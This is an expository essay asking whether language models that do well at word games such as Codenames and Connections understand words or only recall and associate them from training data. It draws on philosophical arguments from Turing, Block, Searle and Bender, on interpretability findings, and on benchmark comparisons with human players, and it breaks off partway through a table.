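# Whether language models that play word games well understand words or match patterns from shared training data

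## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they have become good at crosswords and at party games such as Taboo and Codenames. Some people take good play as evidence that a model grasps what words mean. Sceptics think it has a simpler explanation, which could be memorised answers, learned associations between words, the enormous amount of training text, or a partner that learned from the same text. Experiments can settle the part of this disagreement that is about facts. Another part is about the word "understand", which people use in at least three different senses.

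A move in the word game Codenames illustrates the question. The clue-giver knows which of the 25 words on the board belong to the team and gives a one-word clue with the number of words it refers to. A partner who doesn't know which words are the team's then tries to pick them. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) had language models play each other. In one game, OpenAI's o1-preview gave the clue "Hogwarts, 3", and its partner correctly picked SCHOOL, SPELL and LION from a board that also held SINK, LEMON, EMBASSY and PARACHUTE.

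One explanation is that the clue-giver used knowledge of what Hogwarts is, a school in the Harry Potter novels where children learn spells and one house has a lion as its emblem, and judged that its partner would see the same links. Another is that the training text includes a vast amount of writing about Harry Potter in which "Hogwarts" appears near those words, and a system that tracks only which words appear near each other could produce the same clue. The partner was a second copy of o1-preview, so it had all the same links. Both explanations lead to the same move, so watching more moves of this sort would not help much in deciding between them.

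### Pre-training and what comes after it

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe it in *Speech and Language Processing* as a guessing game. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then supplies the real next token and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable in that context. It then repeats the process for the following token. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

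A model can learn a good deal from predicting the next word. To predict the last word of "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers", it helps to know that roses and dahlias are flowers. For other sentences, it helps to know arithmetic or who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Because models learn vocabulary and facts about the world from the same task, it is hard to test one without the other.

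Three shorter stages usually follow. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment trains it to give responses that people or other models rank higher. Finally, developers reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics, and it learns to write out steps of reasoning before answering. The last stage matters for word games because a model that reasons in writing can propose a clue, then check the board for words the clue might wrongly suggest.

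Two small cases help show whether prediction can yield meaning at all. In *Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work*, Chen and Pu (2026) propose a teaching game in which the player sees ten or twelve coloured shapes and guesses which sequences of them belong to a hidden set. Each shape secretly stands for an English word, and the sequences follow English grammar. A player can learn which shape tends to follow which without knowing that one of them means "ball", which is roughly how a sceptic pictures a language model.

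The other case comes from an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi" reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes well over rice and that its leaves come with salty sauces. The reader correctly concludes that ongchoi is a leafy green. The reader learned this from text alone but already knew about garlic and spinach, while the player with the shapes has no such knowledge to draw on.

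### Word vectors and cosine similarity

The idea that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning has a mathematical form. A word vector is a list of numbers standing for a word, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The simplest kind just counts neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia, where each cell shows how often the column word appears near the row word:

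| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ². Dividing by the lengths stops frequent words from looking similar to everything. With counts like these, the cosine ranges from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same neighbours in the same proportions). For "cherry" and "information", the top line is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. The lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018, compared with 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

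Working systems use denser vectors, typically of a few hundred numbers, from methods such as word2vec and GloVe. GloVe is still in use; *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) documents a new set of English vectors. A program can play Codenames using only these vectors. As guesser, it ranks the words on the board by their cosine with the clue. As clue-giver, it searches its vocabulary for a word close to several of its team's words and further from all the other words on the board. Nothing in the procedure represents what a lion is or who the partner is.

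Stephenson and colleagues think it unlikely that such a program could have found "Hogwarts", and point out that none of the vector programs they tested had the word in its vocabulary. But Jurafsky and Martin describe other vectors that do include it. When the vectors were built from only the two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. When they were built from five words on either side, the nearest neighbours were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". A program using the wider kind would easily connect "Hogwarts" with SPELL, and with some luck might also connect it with LION. So the sceptic's account of the move is at least possible.

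Language models also compute with vectors, but unlike word2vec, they recompute them at every layer based on the surrounding text. Word2vec gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same numbers beside a river as in a financial report, an example Millière and Buckner (2024) use in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* to show the method's limits. The claim that a language model plays by word association is therefore a hypothesis about what all its layers do together, and the network's design does not settle whether it is true.

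### Three senses of "understanding"

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that much of the debate goes wrong by treating understanding as one thing. Three senses matter here.

Functional understanding is the ability to use a word correctly in new situations: to define it, paraphrase it, draw conclusions from it, or choose it as a clue that a particular partner will follow. It overlaps with what the philosopher Diego Marconi called inferential competence, which is skill with the relations between words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) defends the view that rules of use determine what a word means. For people who hold that view, there may be little more to understanding than functional understanding.

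Referential understanding means that one's words are about things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) uses apples to explain the worry: a model that learned from text alone has never touched or tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges, so it is unclear how its word "apples" could refer to them. People can also understand a word in one sense but not the other. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) observes that someone can know a fair amount about the meaning of "aardvark" without being able to point one out.

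Experiential understanding requires a conscious experience of grasping a word. Some philosophers consider such experience part of what understanding means; Millière and Buckner cite John Searle as one who ties understanding to consciousness.

Codenames directly tests functional understanding and very little else. Its clues and answers are all words, so a player that knows a lot about how people use "lion" could do as well as a zookeeper. The version with picture cards would test one part of referential understanding, the ability to recognise things. No version obviously tests for experience, since players with and without it could make the same moves throughout.

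### Recall and association

Sceptics often say that a model is "pattern matching", a phrase that covers two different processes. Evidence against one may not be evidence against the other.

Recall is giving an answer stored from the training text, with little or no working out. The extreme case is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which looks up its replies in a list that a large team has written in advance to cover every possible question. A milder case could arise in Taboo, where a player describes a word without using it or certain related words. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a game in which a Llama model had to describe "ugly" and offered "Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression." This reads much like a dictionary entry, and the model may have done little more than retrieve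 one. Researchers use the term contamination when the test questions or their answers are in the training data.

Association is choosing words by how strongly they go together in text, without representing what they mean or what a partner knows. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a word2vec program that offered the clue "Deer, 3" for BUCK, BEAR and ROBIN. A buck is a deer, but the program included BEAR and ROBIN because their vectors were closer to "deer" than those of the other words on the board. Association can produce such a clue even if nobody has played that board before, so showing that a puzzle is new rules out recall of its answer but not association.

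To separate association from functional understanding, a test has to change something that matters to the meaning or to the partner while keeping the word statistics the same. Suppose the clue-giver in the opening example learns that its partner has never heard of Harry Potter. A player with functional understanding drops "Hogwarts" and settles for "Magic, 1", to get SPELL. A purely associative player still gives "Hogwarts", because the distances between the words have not changed.

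Concluding that a model merely associates because its workings are statistical is a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. They compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Both sides agree that the model does arithmetic, so the sceptic has to show that the arithmetic leaves out meaning and the partner's point of view.

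### The argument and its rivals

The case for understanding, as people usually make it, runs like this:

1. Nothing can play this game well without understanding words.
2. The model plays it well.
3. Therefore the model understands words.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Researchers who build game-playing programs often assume something close to premise 1. Koyyalagunta, Sun and colleagues write in *Playing Codenames with Language Graphs and Word Embeddings* (2021) that a player's strategy in a word game depends on understanding how words relate to each other. This is hard to dispute for human players.

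Premise 1 needs an extra assumption when applied to models, namely that they misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct interpretation. People's interpretations form a small set, F_h, because their mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a short list of questions, a "keystone", that no interpretation in F_h except f* gets entirely right. But a model may have an interpretation outside F_h that matches f* on every keystone question and differs from it elsewhere. That model would pass the exam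 without having the concept. Premise 1 is therefore an empirical claim about how models go wrong, and the rules of Codenames cannot guarantee it.

Four explanations account for good play without assuming the kind of understanding in question. Each predicts a failure the others do not.

If a model succeeds through recall, it should do well on puzzles that were online before its training and worse on equally hard ones written later. The clearest sign of recall would be a stale answer, where the model gives the old solution to a well-known puzzle that someone has altered so that its solution changes.

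Pre-trained rules are the rules and good strategies of a game that a model learned from text before playing it. If they explain how well a model plays, it should handle new boards and new words but struggle when the rules change. For instance, if the guesser had to pick the words *least* related to the clue, a model relying on what it has read about ordinary Codenames would keep reverting to the ordinary game.

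If a model wins at word games because it knows more, its lead over people should be uneven. Jurafsky and Martin give estimates of 30,000 to 100,000 words for the vocabulary of a young American adult, while a model's training data includes nearly every word in print, along with the plots of most novels. The model's advantage should be large where a puzzle depends on a rare word or an obscure fact, and smaller where all the words are common or the human players may look things up. Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, recommends games as tests partly because a designer can control how much knowledge of the world they require. Codenames allows little of this control, since almost any word is a legal clue. This explanation is also the most favorable to the model, because a player can know a great deal and understand it too. But it weakens the inference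 that a model that beats people understands words better than they do.

The explanation that models do well because their partners were trained on the same data applies only to games with a partner. It predicts high scores in self-play, where all the players on a team are copies of one model, and lower scores in cross-play, where the teammate is a different model or a person. Stephenson and colleagues describe "Perry, 2" as a clue for MEXICO and BERRY. A program with the same word vectors can easily interpret this clue, but it makes almost no sense to a person. "Hogwarts, 3" makes sense to people who know the Harry Potter books, which is weak evidence that it isn't a private code between two copies of o1-preview.

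These explanations can all be true of one model at once, so a test that rules out recall does not rule out the others. If a model has functional understanding, it should still play well after all these changes, though not necessarily as well as before. People also play worse when the rules of a familiar game change or when they play with a stranger, so a drop in a model's score means little until someone has tested human players with the same change.

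## Whether any game score could show understanding

Some philosophers think that no word-game test, however well designed, could show whether a model understands words. Even if a model had a perfect record at Codenames, they would say that it understands nothing. Others think that understanding words just means using them well in enough situations, so a varied enough record of good play would show understanding. Most of these arguments are older than language models, and each depends on a premise that its opponents have disputed.

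### Turing's test and Block's table

In 1950, Alan Turing argued for judging machines by their behaviour. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One of his examples resembles a word game. An examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" wouldn't do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use questions like these to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. Turing saw no good reason to give a machine less credit than a student for the same answers.

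The argument relies on consistency. We can't look inside other people's minds either, so anyone who accepts talk as good enough evidence for people but wants more from a machine should explain why. Mancoridis and colleagues offer a reason, which is that models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. That justifies giving models longer and stranger tests, but it doesn't make their answers irrelevant. Turing also claimed less than people often suppose. He meant the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, as McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. In a 1952 radio broadcast, Turing described it only as near enough to the question of whether machines think.

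Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacks the idea, starting with the problem that human judges can be fooled. Block describes a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If the user mentioned a father, it asked what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A game score avoids this problem because it depends on whether the guesser picks the team's word, which requires no judge.

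Block then did away with the judge and gave his opponents the best definition he could find. On this definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. His argument against it has two premises:

1. A machine could have this capacity just by looking up each reply in a stored table.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.

Block's machine has a table of every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It repeats the search as each new remark is added. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. It follows that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that how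 a machine arrives at its replies matters too. Block still thought that Martians who talked and behaved like us would count as intelligent, even if their psychology ran on quite different principles.

McDermott accepts the first premise and disputes the second. Suppose that researchers one day write a program that models a human mind. Software could then automatically convert it into a table by working out all its replies in advance, as programmers already do to speed up slow programs. If the original program had thoughts, it is hard to say when they would disappear during the conversion. McDermott suggests that the table seems stupid because people picture the simple lookup step and forget how enormous the table is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, so an observer wouldn't need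 to look inside.

Another objection is that no such table could exist. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot argue this way, saying that Turing was talking about machines in the actual world, where nobody will ever encounter Block's. The lecture notes *The mind as computer 1* quote Block's reply that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. This is a fair answer for a philosopher analysing a concept. But someone who wants to know how an actual model won a game can rule out impossible machines, and for Codenames it is easy to work out how much that excludes.

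### Counting the boards

With a list of 400 words and 25 words to a board, the number of different boards is

400! / (25! × 375!) ≈ 3 × 10³⁹

A clue-giver's table would need an entry for every set of 25 words and every way of dividing them between the teams. Even if each of Llama 3.1 405B's 15 trillion training tokens had been a complete board with a good clue, the training data would have covered fewer than one board in 10²⁶. So a model that plays well on randomly dealt boards isn't recalling whole boards. It could be recalling them in a test that reuses the same hundred published boards, because those could easily be in the training data.

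A model could still recall clues for small groups of words. The 400 words in Codenames make only 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million sets of three. People discuss clues online, and a large network could store a good clue for many pairs. It would then only have to check that the clue didn't also suggest one of the other team's words.

Playing by association needs even less storage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 possible clues, a program could store one number for each combination of clue and board word, measuring how strongly the two are associated. Those 20 million numbers would fit on a phone, and the program could use them to play any of the 3 × 10³⁹ boards. The table has a single row of 400 numbers for "Hogwarts", one for each board word. About 7 × 10³⁵ boards contain SCHOOL, SPELL and LION, and on all of them the program would read the same three numbers from that row, then compare them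 with the numbers for the other 22 words.

McDermott mentions Dowe and Hájek's proposal to add a size limit to Turing's test, so that a program could pass only by compressing information about the world. The limit would exclude Block's machine, but the 20 million numbers would easily fit within it.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument is broader than Block's, since it would apply to every possible program. He first directed it at a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. People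 outside pass in stories and questions. He follows the rules to pass back symbols, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. So running the program isn't enough to understand Chinese, and the same holds for any other program.

The room could also play Codenames. Someone passes in 25 Chinese words, marked to show which belong to the team, and Searle follows the rulebook and passes out the Chinese for "Hogwarts" and the number 3. The team wins as often as it would with a fluent speaker giving the clues. On his view, the score would not be evidence of whether he understood the clue, and he would say the same about a computer's score. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says his own German is worse than his French, but he puts a computer's understanding at zero,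 like a car's.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle responds that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This doesn't obviously follow. A person's visual system works out distances from small differences between what the two eyes see, and most people couldn't do the geometry if asked. So part of a person can do something that the person, in the ordinary sense, can't. Searle would say that the Chinese-handling part of him knows only that one squiggle follows another, while the English-speaking part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. But this assumes the point in dispute, and Searle makes the same complaint about the systems reply,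 which he says simply insists that the system must understand.

Critics also question how far to trust the intuition in the second premise. Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that gets its conclusion by making important details hard to imagine. Speed is one such detail. Llama 3.1 405B does roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one per second would need about 25,000 years. Nobody knows what it would be like to have done this, or whether anything in the process would count as understanding. Searle can reply that speed makes no difference in principle, and he may be right, but most people's confidence about the room comes from picturing a man who can finish the task with a book in an afternoon.

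### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a narrower argument, which objected to what language models learn from rather than to computers as such. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes its definitions of form and meaning from their paper. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on text can't learn meaning, because it gets only form, and nothing in the form reveals what it is related to.

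They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can make small talk without being detected. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across sticks or bears, so it can't give useful help.

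In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe the problem as the octopus being unable to pick out a coconut, however well it uses the word. The octopus could play Codenames over the cable for years without revealing this, because no one in the ordinary game has to point at the object a word refers to.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted specific things that models would fail to do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* recalls one prediction, that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only on prediction, could do such sums that same year. Bender and Koller may have underestimated how much a model can learn from form and still be right that it can't learn reference that way. But GPT-3's success makes their bear example less convincing, because readers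 can't know what an octopus with the whole internet on its cable would say about using sticks against a bear.

Developers now also train models by rewarding them when the code they write works, which connects the text of a program with what the program does. *Polly wants a better argument* maintains that modern models therefore seem to have access to the meaning of Java, and adds that this might even support the theory that meaning needs grounding. On this view, an argument about systems that only predict strings no longer covers the leading models, and defenders of the original argument need new premises to apply it to them.

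The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In the passage that *Artificial nor intelligent* quotes, a language model stitches together linguistic forms it has seen according to how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The paper adds that the result still seems meaningful because readers bring their own competence with language to it. This applies to Codenames when the guesser is a person. If a model gives a vague clue and the person works out a sensible reading, the person deserves some of the credit for the correct guess.

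Bender has since put the point more strongly. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in which she said that when a model's output is correct, it is "just by chance", and compared asking a model a question to shaking a Magic 8 Ball. A word game can test the literal version of this claim. There are 2,300 ways to choose three words from a full board, so a random guesser would find exactly the intended three once in 2,300 tries on average, and models do far better than that. But she may mean that nothing in the process aims at a correct answer, so that being right is a side effect of sounding right, and a score can't refute that claim.

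*Hunting undead stochastic parrots* finds at least seven claims in the phrase "stochastic parrot". One is that models are only tables of which word follows which, which the post counts as refuted. Another is that training produces a brittle imitation of competence that will collapse when conditions change, which experiments can check. A third is that using language means taking responsibility for what one says. No amount of skill would satisfy someone who holds this third view, because the model would still lack the necessary social position. According to the post, people move between these claims without noticing, so a refutation of one never seems to count.

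Mitchell returned to the phrase in a March 2026 blog post, *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*. She distinguishes AI systems, which she says are not stochastic parrots, from the language models inside them. She also warns that people tend to assume that humanlike output comes from a humanlike mechanism. According to a passage quoted in the discussion below the post, "parrot" meant that the model uses learned representations to repeat smaller spans of text that would probably come next, not that it plays text back verbatim. That is closer to association than to recall, so the board count is not evidence against it. A product that drafts a clue, checks it against the board and revises it is a system in Mitchell's sense, so its success is evidence about the system and doesn't contradict what she says about the model alone.

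### Meaning as use and as conceptual role

Bender and Koller's argument depends on meaning being a relation to something outside language. People who deny this usually start from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked readers to look at what people do with a word instead of looking for the thing it stands for. He called the mixture of talk and activity in which words are used a "language-game". In his first example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. Someone who always responds correctly has mastered the word in that game, and there is no further fact about what "slab" means there.

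Codenames differs from the language-game in Wittgenstein's example, so skill at it need not show mastery of the words. The assistant in the example fetches a real slab as part of a building job, and one who could only name other words that go with "slab" would be of no use. *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, which sympathises with this tradition, accepts that even an account based on rules of inference needs some contact with the world. A speaker has to get from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and from some sentences to doing something.

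Piantadosi and Hill defend a version that fits text-only models better, in which a concept's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts. They first argue that reference can't fix meaning, because "justice" has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion" is easy to understand although there aren't any. Their main example is the postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a pheromone if intelligent ants ran the post office. Nobody has considered all of these in advance, but everyone can recognise them as stamps, because the meaning of "stamp" lies in its connections to payment, letters and delivery. A stamp is roughly what someone pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered.

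Piantadosi and Hill next argue that text carries information about these connections. People used their concepts to write it, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text, much as astronomers can infer gravity from the movements of the moon. As evidence, they cite research in which a model that had learned only from text recovered much of the geometry of colour (which colours are close to which). On this account, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means even though it doesn't know what coconuts look like, just as people meant something by "water" before they knew it was H₂O.

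How much this helps a Codenames player depends on what a conceptual role includes. Millière and Buckner note that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to what follows from a concept and how it combines with others. Besides placing "buck" close to "deer", a player with the concept knows that a buck is male and that a toy buck isn't an animal. The table of 20 million numbers captures only closeness, which is enough to score well in ordinary Codenames. Taboo requires more, because a player describing a word usually has to say something true of what it names.

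Piantadosi and Hill also say that nobody can determine what a model means from its design, training data or training goal. One has to find out how its internal states relate to one another. Doing well at a task that needs the right relations is indirect evidence that the model has them.

### Reference borrowed from other speakers

One can also agree with Bender and Koller that words need a connection to things but deny that the speaker has to make it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, begins with ants that happen to leave tracks in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student named Luke sends the same words in a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved it.

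Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken line of text, so the one substantial thing he believes about him is false. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. Philosophers call this view externalism. It also explains how someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can use the word "beech" to refer to beeches, by relying on experts who can. A language model learns from text that the same community wrote. If the model counts as a member of that community, its word "lion" refers to lions even though it has never seen one.

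In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen think that chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants, since they converse in fairly ordinary ways. The main difficulty is that a speaker may have to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as the community does. Small children manage this without any theory of reference, so the standard can't be very high, but ants certainly don't meet it. The paper doesn't decide whether models meet it.

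*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this point. Externalism shows that people can refer to things they know little about, but even without that knowledge, Luke still intends to talk about whoever "Peano" names, so his case doesn't support the idea that a system with no intentions could refer. This seems a good objection to anyone who thinks externalism alone settles the matter. Whether it defeats the claim about models depends on whether they have the modest kind of intentions that children have, and neither side has shown whether they do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises the separate worry that inherited histories may explain how a model's words connect with earlier human uses but don't fully describe other aspects of its reference.

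Game scores have very little to do with whether a model's words refer to anything. Luke refers to Peano even though he gets everything about him wrong, so a model might refer to lions even if it lost every game of Codenames. If a model lacked the necessary intention, its words would refer to nothing, however many games it won.

### Understanding in several kinds

Researchers are divided on this. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell of the parrot paper) and David Krakauer responded to the split by suggesting that there are distinct modes of understanding with different strengths, which a science of intelligence could compare.

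Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a scheme that researchers can check against what they find inside models. They take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections and distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the pattern affects what the model writes.
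- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes. Small networks that learned from Othello moves do this with the state of the board.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule.

The example of the third level bears on Block's argument. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. There are 12,769 such sums. At first the network memorised the ones in its training set and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it was almost perfect on sums it had never seen. The researchers found that it had come to represent numbers as rotations around a circle, where a full turn leads back to the start. The network had changed from something like Block's table to a method of adding, but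 its score on the training sums was the same before and after, so the change could be detected only by testing it on new sums or examining its internals.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a large model as a "motley mix" in which memorised text, rough shortcuts and general methods all work on the same problem at once, rather than one neatly replacing another. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that favours sports in general and another that links Jordan to basketball. Sometimes the worse mechanism has more influence on the answer. Researchers identified a circuit that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but models are still less likely to accept a valid syllogism about apples being vegetations and vegetations being institutions, because the content is absurd.

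If clue-giving works the same way, asking whether "Hogwarts, 3" came from association or from understanding may be a mistake. One pathway might have supplied words that often occur near "Hogwarts" while another represented it as a school with lessons and an emblem, with both contributing to the clue. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that an observer can't infer even from broad success which kind of mechanism produced it. They agree with Block that the process matters, and disagree with Searle, who held that running a program could never be enough by itself.

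One objection to Beckmann and Queloz's account is that it defines understanding in a way that suits machines. Searle would deny that a pattern of activity is about a bridge just because it responds to bridges and influences the output. Beckmann and Queloz reply that training selects such patterns for the job they do, so a pattern can misfire by that standard, as one did when the model claimed to be a bridge. This reply addresses what makes a representation right or wrong, but it doesn't satisfy someone who thinks understanding a word requires an experience of grasping it, and they don't claim that it does.

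### Which results could change whose mind

People who hold these views disagree about which sense of understanding matters, so a result that one finds decisive can be irrelevant to another.

| Argument | Sense of understanding | Game result that could move someone who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's case for behaviour | Functional | Failures that no competent speaker would make |
| Block's table | Functional, with a condition on how the answers arise | Good play on more boards than a table could hold, though this rules out only recall |
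| Chinese room | Referential and experiential | None |
| Octopus | Referential | A text-only model matching unfamiliar words to pictures or objects |
| Parrots, as a claim about brittleness | Functional | Good play after the rules and puzzles change |
| Parrots, as a claim about responsibility | None of the three; it concerns social standing | None |
| Conceptual role | Functional | Clues that show no grasp of what follows from a word |
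| Borrowed reference | Referential | Almost none, since a bad player's words can refer |
| Beckmann and Queloz's levels | Functional, with a condition on the mechanism | Play on new cases, together with evidence from inside the model |

The octopus row applies only to models trained on text alone, because those are the models Bender and Koller's argument covered. Many current models also train on images. If one of them did well at the picture version of Codenames, Bender and Koller could accept the result and say that the training images had supplied what text alone could not.

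Someone who accepts Searle's argument can still find scores useful. A person who relies on the Chinese room for translations wants to know whether it will translate the next story correctly, and its record on unfamiliar stories is good evidence about that, whether or not Searle understands the stories.

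## Scores in word games and puzzles compared with human players

In 2024, the best language models failed most of the time at Connections, a newspaper puzzle that experienced players usually solved. By early 2025, one model was winning almost every game. People had drawn conclusions from the earlier failures, and those conclusions now have to be consistent with the later successes.

### How Connections works

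The New York Times released a trial version of Connections in June 2023 and launched it officially in August, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, which hosted a talk by one of the newspaper's games developers. Players sort a grid of 16 words into four groups of four, each with a common link. The groups are coloured by difficulty, from yellow (the easiest) through green and blue to purple (the hardest). On the newspaper's site, players submit one group at a time, and the game tells them when they are one word away. Four mistakes end the game.

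Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, give an example whose grid includes these nine words:

APARTMENT, FOLLOWERS, INSULTS, LEMMINGS, LIKES, PUPPETS, SHARES, SHEEP, SHOVELS

LIKES, INSULTS, APARTMENT and SHOVELS form a group because "digs" can stand for all four: a person who likes something digs it, digs are insults, someone's digs are their apartment, and a person who shovels digs. FOLLOWERS belongs with LEMMINGS, PUPPETS and SHEEP, all words for people who conform, and SHARES goes in another group. LIKES, FOLLOWERS and SHARES are a decoy because they look like a group about social media, perhaps with INSULTS as the fourth. Choosing that group would leave the group with LEMMINGS one word short and APARTMENT and SHOVELS with no group.

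The decoy would lead a player relying only on association to pick the wrong four, because LIKES, FOLLOWERS and SHARES often appear together in text, while APARTMENT and SHOVELS rarely do. *Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025) compared real Connections grids with grids that combined groups from different puzzles at random, which removes most of the deliberate overlap. Models did worse on the real grids. The puzzle setter meant the overlaps to fool people too, so this drop doesn't distinguish models from human players.

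### The results from 2024

*AI systems' ability to solve the New York Times' connections puzzle* reports that GPT-4 solved about 29% of the puzzles in an early test at New York University. GPT-4 did much better than programs that used only word vectors. The groups' difficulty for the models roughly matched the newspaper's colour-coded ranking. According to NYU Tandon, the models improved noticeably when the researchers told them to write out their reasoning.

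Samadarshi and colleagues ran a larger test with 438 puzzles and five models. The prompt included the rules, some tips and three solved examples, and each model had one attempt at the whole grid with no feedback. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completely solved 18% of the puzzles. Mistral Large 2 didn't find a single correct group in 42% of them.

Twelve novices together played 100 of the puzzles under the same one-attempt rule, and five regular players played 50. The regular players found 3.06 of the four groups on average, against Claude's 1.78 on the same puzzles, and completely solved over 60% of them, against Claude's 20%. The paper's description of the novices as slightly better than Claude holds only for complete solutions, since novices found 1.37 groups on average and Claude found 1.52. All the players were volunteers whom the researchers knew, so neither group necessarily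 represents the public.

Three linguists then labelled all 1,752 groups by the main kind of knowledge each requires:

| Knowledge needed | Example | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
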